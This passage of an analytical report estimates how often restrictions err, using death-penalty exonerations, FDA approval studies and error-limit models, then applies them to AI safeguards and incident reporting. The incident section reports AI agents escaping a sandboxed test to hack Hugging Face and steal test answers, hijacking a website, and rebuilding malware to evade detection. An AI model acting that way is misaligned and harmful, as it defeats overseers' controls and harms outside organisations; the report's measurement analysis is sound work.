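This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Its best-known use in estimating wrong decisions concerns the death penalty. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death*, studied all 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004. By the end of 2004, 117 of them (1.6%) had been exonerated.

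That figure underestimates the rate of wrongful death sentences, because most of the defendants either had not yet had a full search for mistakes or could no longer expect one. About 46% were still on death row, some only recently convicted. Another 36% had left death row but remained in prison, usually because a court had replaced the death sentence with life imprisonment. Lawyers and courts examine a case much more closely when the defendant may be executed, and exonerations become far rarer once that threat is gone. The remaining defendants had been executed (13%) or had died of other causes (4%).

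Gross and colleagues therefore asked how many defendants would be exonerated if all of them stayed under threat of execution. They measured time from conviction and treated anyone who left death row without being exonerated as censored. They estimated a 4.1% chance of exoneration within 21 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%), about two and a half times the raw figure.

The method assumes that defendants who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. This is doubtful, and the error could go either way. Courts and governors presumably try hardest to avoid executing the innocent, so the executed were probably guilty more often than the rest, which would make 4.1% too high. But doubts about guilt may also lead a court to replace a death sentence with life, which would make it too low. Gross and colleagues argue that the second effect is larger, since nearly three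 times as many people were resentenced or otherwise taken off death row as were executed.

Critics can also object that some exonerated people may be guilty. *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* points out that not every case in the National Registry of Exonerations, a US database that held 2,364 cases in January 2019, has a clear external test of innocence. The Innocence Project, which counts only people cleared by DNA, had 362. If a fifth of the exonerated death-row defendants were guilty, the estimate would fall from 4.1% to about 3.3%.

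But some innocent people are never exonerated, however long they wait. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* explains that American appeals generally deal with procedural errors, and that exonerations usually come later, when something exceptional such as compelling new evidence turns up. Innocent defendants count as correctly convicted if this never happens. Gross and colleagues think these people far outnumber the guilty people who were exonerated, so they call 4.1% a conservative estimate. This seems plausible, but it is a judgment about unresolved cases, and the survival analysis can't confirm it.

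### Blocks of different ages

The same calculation works for AI restrictions. Suppose the operator of the invented programme tracks 1,000 of its blocks, of which about 917 are wrong. Of the 1,000 blocks, 100 were made 18 months ago, 200 a year ago and 700 six months ago. The operator's staff occasionally re-examine old blocks and withdraw any they find mistaken.

| Time since the block | Blocks still in force and old enough to observe | Withdrawn in this period | Share withdrawn |
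|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Second six months | 270 | 27 | 10% |
| Third six months | 81 | 9 | 11.1% |

The second row starts with 270 because only 300 blocks are old enough to have entered a second period, and staff had already withdrawn 30 of those. The raw share of blocks withdrawn is 136 out of 1,000, or 13.6%. The corrected share is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.889, or 28%, which is the share the operator should expect to withdraw within 18 months if the newer blocks turn out like the older ones.

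Comparing the raw figures for old and new blocks is also misleading, because staff have had longer to withdraw the old ones. They have withdrawn 28% of the oldest blocks and only 10% of the newest, but they withdrew 10% of each group in its first six months, so there is no sign that the operator's classifier has improved.

The corrected figure depends heavily on a few old cases. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 22% to 34%, mostly because only 81 blocks were left to observe in the third period. If the operator has since changed its classifier, those 81 may be a poor guide to newer blocks. This is a serious problem for AI companies, which replace their models quickly. Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5, and an analyst would have to decide whether the newer model's cybersecurity safeguards continued the old restriction or began a new one.

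Correcting for time also doesn't account for mistakes that nobody would ever find. In the invented programme, the true figure is 92%, more than three times the corrected one, because staff re-examine only some of the blocks. On death row, the threat of execution keeps lawyers looking for errors for decades, but hardly anyone keeps looking into a blocked request. If the operator's staff stopped re-examining blocks after 18 months, withdrawals would stop too, and the curve would level off at 28% as if every mistake had been found. To find out whether mistakes remained, the operator would have to keep re-examining some old blocks on a fixed schedule, whether or not anybody had complained.

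## How drug approval tracks its errors over time

Few AI companies have a record long enough to show how their restrictions turned out, but drug regulators do. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective, so every new drug starts out restricted. Years later, researchers can see which approved drugs turned out badly and which refused drugs turned out to be good.

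Statisticians who study drug approval name the two errors the opposite way from this report. Their Type I error, approving a useless or harmful drug, is a false negative in this report, and their Type II error, refusing a good drug, is a false positive.

### Approvals that went badly

Trials before approval can't find every danger. Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appears among 1,000 patients could still affect up to three in 1,000, or 3,000 people if a million take the drug. A six-month trial also wouldn't detect a side effect that takes a year to develop.

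The FDA often orders more research as a condition of approval. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that, for 97 of the 110 new drugs the agency approved from 2009 to 2012, the manufacturer had to carry out at least one study after approval.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) tracked safety problems in the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, following them until February 2017. Fricker's report on the study for the cancer news site ecancer lists 123 safety events: 59 safety communications, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and three withdrawals. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Within ten years, 30.8% of the drugs had at least one event. Calculating that figure requires a correction for events that had not yet had time to happen, because the newest drugs had been on sale for only about six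 years.

Misses made up 1.4% of these approvals if only withdrawals count, and 31% if every safety event does. Withdrawals are too narrow a measure because they leave out most drugs that are safe but useless, as well as harms that nobody reported or traced to the drug. Safety events are too broad a measure because the FDA might well have approved a drug even if it had known about the side effect.

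Cancer drugs show how poorly safety warnings identify bad approvals. Under accelerated approval, the FDA allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market because of an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the manufacturer must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later gave 33 of them full approval, 11 left the market, and the other eight still had accelerated approval. Of the drugs with full approval, about 79% had a later safety action, compared with 55% of those that left the market. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that warnings identify the mistaken approvals. Drugs with a confirmed benefit probably stay on sale longer and reach more patients, which gives side effects more time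 to emerge.

Confirmatory trials measure misses better because they test whether the drug works. Of the 44 cancer drugs whose status had changed, 11 (25%) had left the market. Once the other eight are resolved, the final share will be between 21% and 37%. Not every withdrawal means the approval was a mistake, since a manufacturer may drop a drug that sells badly. The FDA also knowingly accepts weaker evidence for these drugs, so an approval that was wrong by the harm standard may have been right by the evidence standard.

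### Refused drugs that later got through

To count wrongful refusals, researchers can check how many refused drugs the FDA later approved. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014), a study by FDA staff, did this for every new active ingredient that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. It excluded products that weren't treatments and seven applications that companies withdrew before a decision. Of the remaining 302 drugs, the FDA approved 151 at the first attempt and refused the other 151. By June 2013 it had approved 71 of the refused drugs, a median of 435 days after first refusing them.

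The table divides the refusals by the FDA's objection. The last two categories follow from totals in the study.

| Objection at first refusal | Drugs refused | Later approved |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness only | 48 | 15 (31%) |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 (62%) |
| Both | 41 | 13 (32%) |
| Manufacturing or labelling only | 23 | 19 (83%) |
| Total | 151 | 71 (47%) |

Suppose all 71 were good drugs from the start and the 80 the FDA never approved were bad. Then 47% of the refusals would have been wrong by the harm standard. The false positive rate would have been 32%, because the FDA at first refused 71 of 222 good drugs.

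By the evidence standard, the number of wrongful refusals could be close to zero. Sacks and colleagues stress that the FDA turns down many drugs because it has too little information to judge them, not because it has found them unsafe or ineffective. In 24 cases, for example, the right dose was uncertain. A drug resubmitted at a different dose also differs slightly from the product the FDA refused. The refusals most likely to be harmful false positives are those of the 19 drugs that failed only on manufacturing or labelling, since the FDA was already satisfied that they were safe and effective. But some manufacturing faults, such as bacterial toxins in the product, can hurt patients.

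The other 80 refusals may not all have been right either. By June 2013, companies had not resubmitted 64 of these drugs. Many companies presumably had no answer to the FDA's objections, but some may have run out of money for another trial. Companies with the most recent refusals had also had little time to resubmit.

The same data give a rough false negative rate. Of the 222 drugs that the FDA eventually approved (by coincidence, the same number as in the Downing study), only valdecoxib, a painkiller with serious heart and skin side effects, had left the market for safety reasons. If it was the only bad approval and all 80 unapproved drugs deserved refusal, the FDA let through one of 81 bad drugs, or 1.2%. If 31% of the approvals were bad, as counting every safety event would imply, it let through 68 of 148, or 46%.

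The largest gap in these figures is the drugs that companies never submit. Sacks and colleagues cite an estimate that only one in six drugs entering clinical trials reaches the market. Since the FDA eventually approved 73.5% of the drugs in their study, companies apparently never submit about three-quarters of the drugs they start testing in people. Most of these presumably failed their trials. But a company may also drop a good drug because it expects a refusal or can't afford the trials the FDA would demand. If tougher rules discouraged companies from submitting any drug that wasn't very likely to be approved, the FDA would refuse fewer drugs even though more good drugs would never reach patients.

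If British patients can take a drug three years before Americans can, researchers can use the British patients' outcomes to estimate how much harm the delay caused in the United States. Foreign data can also reveal that a regulator approved a harmful drug. The anti-inflammatory drug Oraflex was on sale in the United States until reports of deaths in Britain led to its withdrawal. But a drug may reach Britain first because the manufacturer applied there first, not because the FDA held it up. And if the two regulators disagree, the one that approved the drug may be wrong.

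### What the rejection letters add

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it explains why in a complete response letter. It long treated most of these letters as confidential and left it to companies to describe the refusals. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases gave only 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

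In July 2025, the FDA put more than 200 letters declining to approve drugs into a public database. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, pointed out that the FDA had since approved all of these drugs. In September, the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. The FDA had selected the letters by outcome, so an estimate of how many refused drugs later win approval would be 100% from the first batch and zero from the second.

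A complete series of refusal letters would be much more useful, because outside experts could re-judge a random sample of refusals on the reasons given at the time. They would also need the trial data, which the letters only summarise. But the FDA has published the letters erratically. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reports that the agency stopped in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company petitioned for changes, then posted 14 letters in July. By November it seemed to have stopped again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

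Even a full set of refusals would need a comparison group. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* covers only failed European drug applications from 2021 to 2025, so it can't show whether a weakness common among them is just as common among approved ones.

### The victims nobody sees

Critics of the FDA argue that it wrongly refuses too many drugs because nobody sees the people those refusals hurt. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives the example of a sick boy. If a new drug kills him, reporters interview his parents and officials get the blame. If he dies because the FDA hasn't yet allowed a drug that would have cured him, his parents may never learn that the drug exists. Officials who want to protect their careers will lean towards refusal. The critics add that bad approvals tend to get corrected because injured patients complain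 and sue, while a wrongful refusal gives nobody a reason to reconsider it.

Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. He recounts that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, telling him to "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

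That was clearly a wrongful delay, even by the evidence standard. But one case can't show how common such delays are, and the FDA has since become much faster. The drugs in the Downing study had a median review time of 311 days. Even the critics say that reforms in the 1990s, including fees that drug companies pay for reviews, reduced wrongful refusals without raising the rate of withdrawals. They also concede that AIDS patients, who were well organised, did press the FDA to approve drugs.

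Officials also face pressure to approve. Pharmacy Times reports that in the Downing study, safety events were more common among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline and less common among those it reviewed in under 200 days. Plausibly, reviewers who run out of time approve some drugs they still doubt, while the fastest reviews go to drugs with unusually clear evidence. The study can't confirm this, because the FDA did not choose at random which drugs to review quickly.

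The claim that bad approvals correct themselves is also too optimistic. Patients who get worse on a useless drug will probably blame the disease, so these victims are hidden as well. Even dangerous side effects may go years before anyone acts on them. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a study that found only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's launch.

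The critics are still right that the harm from refusals is usually harder to see, so public complaints tend to make a regulator look too lenient. Whether it is actually too strict depends on how often it makes each error and how much harm each error does.

### Letting the harm from each error set the limit

The usual standard for a drug trial allows at most a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what the limit should be for different diseases. They arrived at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) gave 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer.

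The 2015 version measures harm per patient on a scale from zero (no loss of health) to one (death). Approving a useless drug with side effects costs 0.07, an estimate of the average harm from the adverse effects of medical treatment. Refusing an effective drug costs as much as the disease itself, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The regulator should then approve a drug if:

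chance it works × harm of refusing it > chance it doesn't × harm of approving it

For pancreatic cancer, this means approving any drug with more than a 9% chance of working (0.07 / 0.78). For prostate cancer, the drug would need a 58% chance (0.07 / 0.12).

To turn this into a limit for trials, Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of all tested drugs work. Each trial produces a score that averages zero for useless drugs and d for effective ones, where d is larger in bigger trials. The score at which approval does the least harm is:

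cut-off = d / 2 − ln(harm of refusing / harm of approving) / d

If both errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. The worse it is to refuse a good drug, the lower the cut-off. For pancreatic cancer, the model recommends a trial with 1,027 patients in each group, which makes d about 2.83. The cut-off is then 1.42 − 2.32 / 2.83, or 0.60, and a useless drug has about a 27% chance of scoring higher. (The small difference from 27.9% comes from rounding the harms.)

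The table applies both limits to trials of the recommended size for 1,000 drugs per disease, half of them useless. Total harm is the number of each error multiplied by its harm per patient.

| Disease and limit | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs refused | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, 2.5% | 13 | 96 | 69 |
| Pancreatic cancer, 27.9% | 139 | 6 | 14 |
| Prostate cancer, 2.5% | 13 | 4 | 1.1 |
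| Prostate cancer, 1.2% | 6 | 9 | 0.9 |

For pancreatic cancer, the looser limit lets through 11 times as many useless drugs, but it also approves 90 effective ones that the stricter limit would reject, and it cuts the total harm by about four-fifths. The choice of limit matters much less for prostate cancer. Of the 25 deadly diseases in the 2015 version, 20 had a best limit above 2.5%, and the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer, had one below 2.5%.

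The calculation also works in reverse, from a limit on false positives to the harms that would justify it. A trial with a 2.5% limit and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug would be ideal for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked instead of 50%, the best limit would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. The model also sets the harm of refusing an effective drug equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would cure everybody. If the drug relieved only a tenth of the burden, the best limit for the same trial would fall to about 8%.

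The comparison with prostate cancer has a further problem, because the FDA has traditionally asked for at least two good trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. A useless drug would pass two independent trials only 0.06% of the time, a far stricter standard than 1.2%. So the FDA is probably too strict about pancreatic cancer, but it may not be too lax about prostate cancer.

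### Against fixed error limits

The economist Charles Manski objects to fixed limits altogether. He argues in *Toward Patient-Centered Drug Approval for Treatment of Rare Diseases* that they bias the FDA against new drugs and do not account for how much patients lose from each error. If there is a 20% chance of refusing a drug that would add one month of life, a patient loses 0.2 months on average. If there is a 2.5% chance of refusing one that would add five years, the patient loses 1.5 months on average, although the error is one-eighth as likely.

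Manski would instead require a trial to be large enough to keep patients' average loss from the FDA's decision within a stated limit, compared with the decision of a regulator who knew the truth. If two treatments are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm, so a huge trial to tell them apart is less necessary. This would help people with rare diseases most, because there may be too few of them for a trial of the usual size.

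A fixed limit has the advantage that companies can't negotiate over it. If the limit depended on the severity of the disease, every company would have a reason to argue that the disease its drug treats is more severe than the figures show. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose that patients and other groups advise on the harms while FDA officials alone make the decisions, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. But a fixed limit also implies a judgment about harms, as the backwards calculation shows, and nobody has to defend that judgment because it is unstated.

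Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies the same reasoning to AI regulation. Kaivanto's Type I error is wrongly blocking an innovation, the reverse of the usage in drug approval, so it matches the meaning of "false positive" used here. The decision depends on a ratio:

(chance of harmless × cost of wrongly blocking) / (chance of harmful × cost of wrongly allowing)

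Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and wrongly allowing it would do 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly blocking it. The ratio of the expected harm from blocking it to the expected harm from allowing it is 0.98 / 20, or about 0.05. Kaivanto shows that regulators should block an innovation when this ratio is low enough, allow it when the ratio is high enough, and wait and monitor in between.

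The width of this middle range depends on how well scientists can tell harmful innovations from harmless ones. If they can't at all, the range disappears, and regulators should block an innovation when the ratio is below one and allow it when the ratio is above one. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why people who distrust the science become polarised. They see no reason to wait for more evidence, so each group acts on its own view of how bad each kind of error would be.

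One way to stay in the middle range is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under supervision for a limited time and with a limited number of users. This reduces the harm from wrongly allowing the product while regulators learn more about it. But Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose AI models, because the models have so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate the harm from either error. This objection is strong for a decision about a whole model but weaker for a single safeguard, such as one that blocks questions about lab results, because the people the safeguard affects and the harm it prevents are much easier to identify.

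### How much of this carries over to AI

Weighting errors by the harm they do works for drugs because a controlled trial lets statisticians calculate in advance how often a useless drug will pass and an effective one will fail. AI companies have no comparable trial of what people would do with the answers they request, but they could use the same method if they knew their error rates at different thresholds. Suppose the operator of the invented programme could lower its threshold and catch 50 of its 100 misses, but would make 20,000 more wrong blocks. The false negative rate would fall from 10% to 5%, and the false positive rate would rise from 1% to 3%. The change would be worthwhile only if one miss does more harm than 400 wrong blocks.

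AI products also change too quickly for the FDA's kind of follow-up. The first safety event for a new drug came a median of 4.2 years after approval, whereas Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 12 weeks. At that pace, a company would replace its model about 18 times before a typical problem came to light. The company would do better to track things that last longer than a model, such as a rule about which biology questions to block. Long follow-up still makes sense for downloadable models, since they remain in use after the developer has replaced them.

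Drug approval and AI restrictions differ most in who gets hurt. A patient with pancreatic cancer who takes an unproven drug bears most of the risk and stands to gain from it, so it is reasonable to loosen the limit for more severe diseases. If a chatbot helps someone make a virus, the victims may never have used the chatbot, so a user's urgent need is a much weaker argument for leniency. The damage may also be far out of proportion to the number of users, whereas in the model for drugs, harm grows in proportion to the number of patients.

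The argument about hidden victims applies only partly to AI restrictions. People usually notice when a chatbot blocks them, and they can complain or switch to a competitor, so a company has a commercial reason to avoid wrong blocks. A government that delays a model is more like the FDA, because few people will know what they would have done with the model.

Accelerated approval could be applied in reverse to AI restrictions. A company or government that restricts a model on weak evidence could set a deadline for a test that would show whether the restriction is needed, and lift the restriction if nobody has run the test by then. This would be risky for dangers that take years to appear, because the restriction might end before anyone could detect them.

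Counting refused drugs that later won approval is the easiest method to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI already let people reapply to their trusted-access programmes for security professionals. Each could publish how many refused applicants later got in, broken down by the reason for the first refusal. If a high share of those who had only lacked a document later got in, that would suggest the paperwork was keeping out legitimate users. A low share would prove little, because many honest applicants might have given up after being refused.

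## Incidents: counting the harm that got through

Appeals and reversals mostly reveal restrictions that were too strict. Incidents, meaning harms that occurred and involved an AI system, are the most direct evidence of false negatives, but counting them doesn't give the number of false negatives. If a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's network, the company behind the chatbot may have let through something it should have stopped. But the chatbot may have had no safeguards, or the criminal might have managed just as well without AI.

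### When an incident counts as a miss

An investigator can count an incident as a false negative only if a restriction covered the activity, the restriction failed, and it would have prevented the harm if it had worked.

A recent wave of cyberattacks shows why all three matter. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use software intended for security teams testing their own defences, and that this software directs AI agents through a break-in. The agents run on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, while a reseller sells unauthorised access to a company's hosted model.

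Attacks that use another developer's open model don't count against Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards, which cover only their own models. They may count against the developer that released the open model, or against a government that could have stopped the release. Attacks through resellers count against the company that hosts the model, if the model helped. In those cases two restrictions failed, because the reseller passed the company's account checks and the requests passed its classifiers.

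The third question is the hardest. The NCSC said that the tools gave attackers no capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker, and attackers blocked by one company could often have switched to an open model. Many of the reseller cases may therefore not count as misses by the harm standard. But AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so a block might still have reduced the harm.

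Suppose investigators examine 100 attacks and find that 60 used open models and 40 used resold access to one company's model. In 10 of the 40, the model refused and the attackers did the work some other way. In the other 30 it helped, but in 20 of those the attackers could have done the same damage with an open model. The company then has 30 misses by the rule as written and 10 by the harm standard. If better open models later raise the number of open-model attacks from 60 to 180, the total rises from 100 to 220, while the company's misses stay the same.

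The NCSC gave no such breakdown, so the rise it reported could have happened whether companies' safeguards got better or worse. Even a rise in attacks through resellers wouldn't show that the false negative rate had gone up, because the number of attempts might have risen just as fast.

An incident can count as a miss for one restriction but not for another that was switched off at the time. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of an internal test of their hacking skills and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to see what the models could do. The attack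 therefore doesn't show how often those classifiers miss something. But OpenAI had also confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The attack counts as a miss for the sandbox, which covered this activity but failed to contain it, because a sound sandbox would have prevented the attack.

### What companies have to report

Outsiders can ask these questions only about incidents they hear of. Several governments now require AI developers to report the worst ones.

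The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office without undue delay, along with the steps they took to correct them. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to be reported. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for its signatories, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

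California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
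- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way, so developers there would have to report the same events.

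Most misses would not meet this definition. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to steal the records of a million people. If nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion, the theft falls outside the first three categories. It also falls outside the fourth, because the model didn't deceive its developer. A state that relied on these reports would hear about a catastrophe but not about the thousands of smaller failures it could use to estimate an error rate.

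The Hugging Face attack was an early test of the laws. At a hearing in August, a California emergency-services official said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Mission Local, 2026). Arnold and Llerena had already reached a similar view. Nobody was injured, so only the fourth category could apply, and they doubted that the attack met all of its conditions. The agents may have just used every available means to solve the task, which is not clearly deception, and the attack was a long way from causing mass casualties.

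European law may treat the same attack differently. OpenAI told the AI Office about it, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If an event counts as an incident under EU law but not under California law, the two totals can't be compared.

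California has not yet published an official count of incidents. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) says the state will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027. The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether none occurred or companies failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

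The reports may also lack the detail needed to attribute an incident to a failed restriction. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They want developers to explain how hard the sandbox was to escape, how they noticed the breach and whether they had seen similar incidents before. The answers would show which restriction failed and whether a better one would have helped. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California will have to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

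### The misses Anthropic found itself

Companies also look for misses themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These include cyberattacks, fraud, biological misuse and illicit distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers without permission.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

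Clearly, Anthropic's rules covered this activity and its safeguards failed for a while. It is less certain that better safeguards would have prevented the harm. Anthropic tries to judge each operation's "uplift", or how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have done without it. It acknowledges that anyone can download tools that reproduce much of what the attackers built.

The report gives a minimum number of misses, one for each operation in which Claude did harmful work before Anthropic intervened. It can't be used to estimate a false negative rate, for three reasons.

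Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its report and says they "aren't typical misuse". So many ordinary frauds could have got through in the same months without appearing in it.

An operation is also a different unit from a request or an account. The espionage group presumably sent Claude a great many requests, so its campaign could count as one miss or as thousands. One of the ShinyHunters attackers spent about three weeks using an AI key stolen from a victim. If Anthropic counted accounts, it would have to decide whether a ban after three weeks was a success or a failure. It seems most accurate to call it both, because the ban eventually worked but the classifiers had missed the earlier harmful requests.

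The third problem is that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many malicious operations it stopped before they did any harm. Suppose it missed 30. Its false negative rate for operations would be 50% if it stopped another 30, but 0.1% if it stopped 29,970. Outsiders can't infer the number of stopped operations from the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, because many of those bans had nothing to do with malicious operations.

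Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation. It credits strong safeguards for limiting what those models can do in cyberattacks. That may be right, but there was also less opportunity for misuse, because Fable was on sale for only about two of the eight months and far fewer people could use Mythos. Any harm that followed from a flagged request might also be counted as misuse of the Opus model that answered it as a fallback.

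### A ceiling on recall

Confirmed misses can still prove something about recall, the share of harmful cases that an operator restricts. Agarwal and colleagues derive a ceiling that mirrors their lower bound on wrong restrictions. Let T be the number of correct restrictions and FN the number of misses, so that recall is T / (T + FN). Let C be the number of misses that the operator has confirmed, and δ the share of these that weren't really misses. There are at least (1 − δ) × C misses, so:

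recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ) × C)

The ceiling holds whatever share of misses people report, and every further confirmed miss lowers it.

The operator doesn't know T, the number of its restrictions that were correct. But T can't be larger than the total number of restrictions, so using that total gives a valid, though generous, ceiling on recall. In the paper's illustration, a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and confirms 140,000 misses. Its recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. If it had promised 95%, it would have broken its promise, and no one would need to review a random sample to find out.

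T has to include correct restrictions of every kind. Suppose a company's classifier correctly bans 9,000 malicious accounts, its fraud team correctly bans another 11,000, and outside reports reveal 1,000 malicious accounts that both missed. An analyst who counted only the classifier's bans would put the ceiling at 9,000 / 10,000, or 90%. The correct ceiling is 20,000 / 21,000, or 95.2%. If the target were 95%, the analyst would report a breach that the records don't prove. Agarwal and colleagues consider the need to count every kind of restriction the method's main weakness, since platforms typically remove content in several ways. An AI company may restrict use through the model's own training, a classifier, account bans or rejected applications, and it would have to count the correct restrictions from all of them.

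As with overturns, the evidence and the rule must be the same as in the original decision, and this condition is hard to meet for AI incidents. A request for a list of a firm's suppliers may look harmless until somebody uses the answer in a fraud. Allowing the request was a miss by the harm standard, but no reviewer could have known that at the time. If the operator judges its restrictions by the evidence standard, it should treat such cases as part of δ.

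In the invented programme, 20 of the 100 missed requests cause visible harm. The operator receives reports of six of these and traces them to its own model. With 10,890 blocks, the ceiling on recall is 10,890 / 10,896, or 99.94%, while the true recall is 90%.

Even if the operator traced all 100 misses, the ceiling on recall would fall only to 99.1%. The operator doesn't know that 9,990 of its blocks were wrong, so it has to allow for the possibility that they were right. To prove from these records that recall was below 95%, it would need more than 573 confirmed misses. If it knew that just 900 blocks were correct, the six traced misses would give a ceiling of 99.3%, and all 100 would give exactly 90%. An operator whose blocks have low precision therefore can't learn much about recall from incidents until it finds out how many of those blocks were right.

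### Most harms go unreported

Drug regulators have long had the same difficulty with side effects. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of side effects that doctors and others failed to report. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

Dividing the number of reports by the share of harms reported would correct for this, but the result depends heavily on that share. If 6% of harms are reported, six reports would imply 100 harms, but at the ends of that middle range they would imply 33 or 300. In the invented programme, 20% of misses cause visible harm and the operator traces 30% of those, so it traces 6% of all misses. Dividing by the drug figure would therefore give the right answer, but only by coincidence, and the operator would have no way of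 knowing it was right.

The share for AI could easily be lower than for drugs. A doctor who suspects a side effect usually knows which drug the patient took. The victim of a cyberattack has to discover the attack, work out that the attacker used AI, and identify the model. The AI company then has to match the attack to an account. The NCSC says current attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, which helps victims discover an attack, but detecting a tool may not reveal which model was running it.

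The share of incidents that gets reported also changes over time. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all made further incidents public. Reuters then linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. A plot of these incidents by disclosure date would show a jump after July, but at least one of them happened earlier, and some of the apparent rise came from people looking harder.

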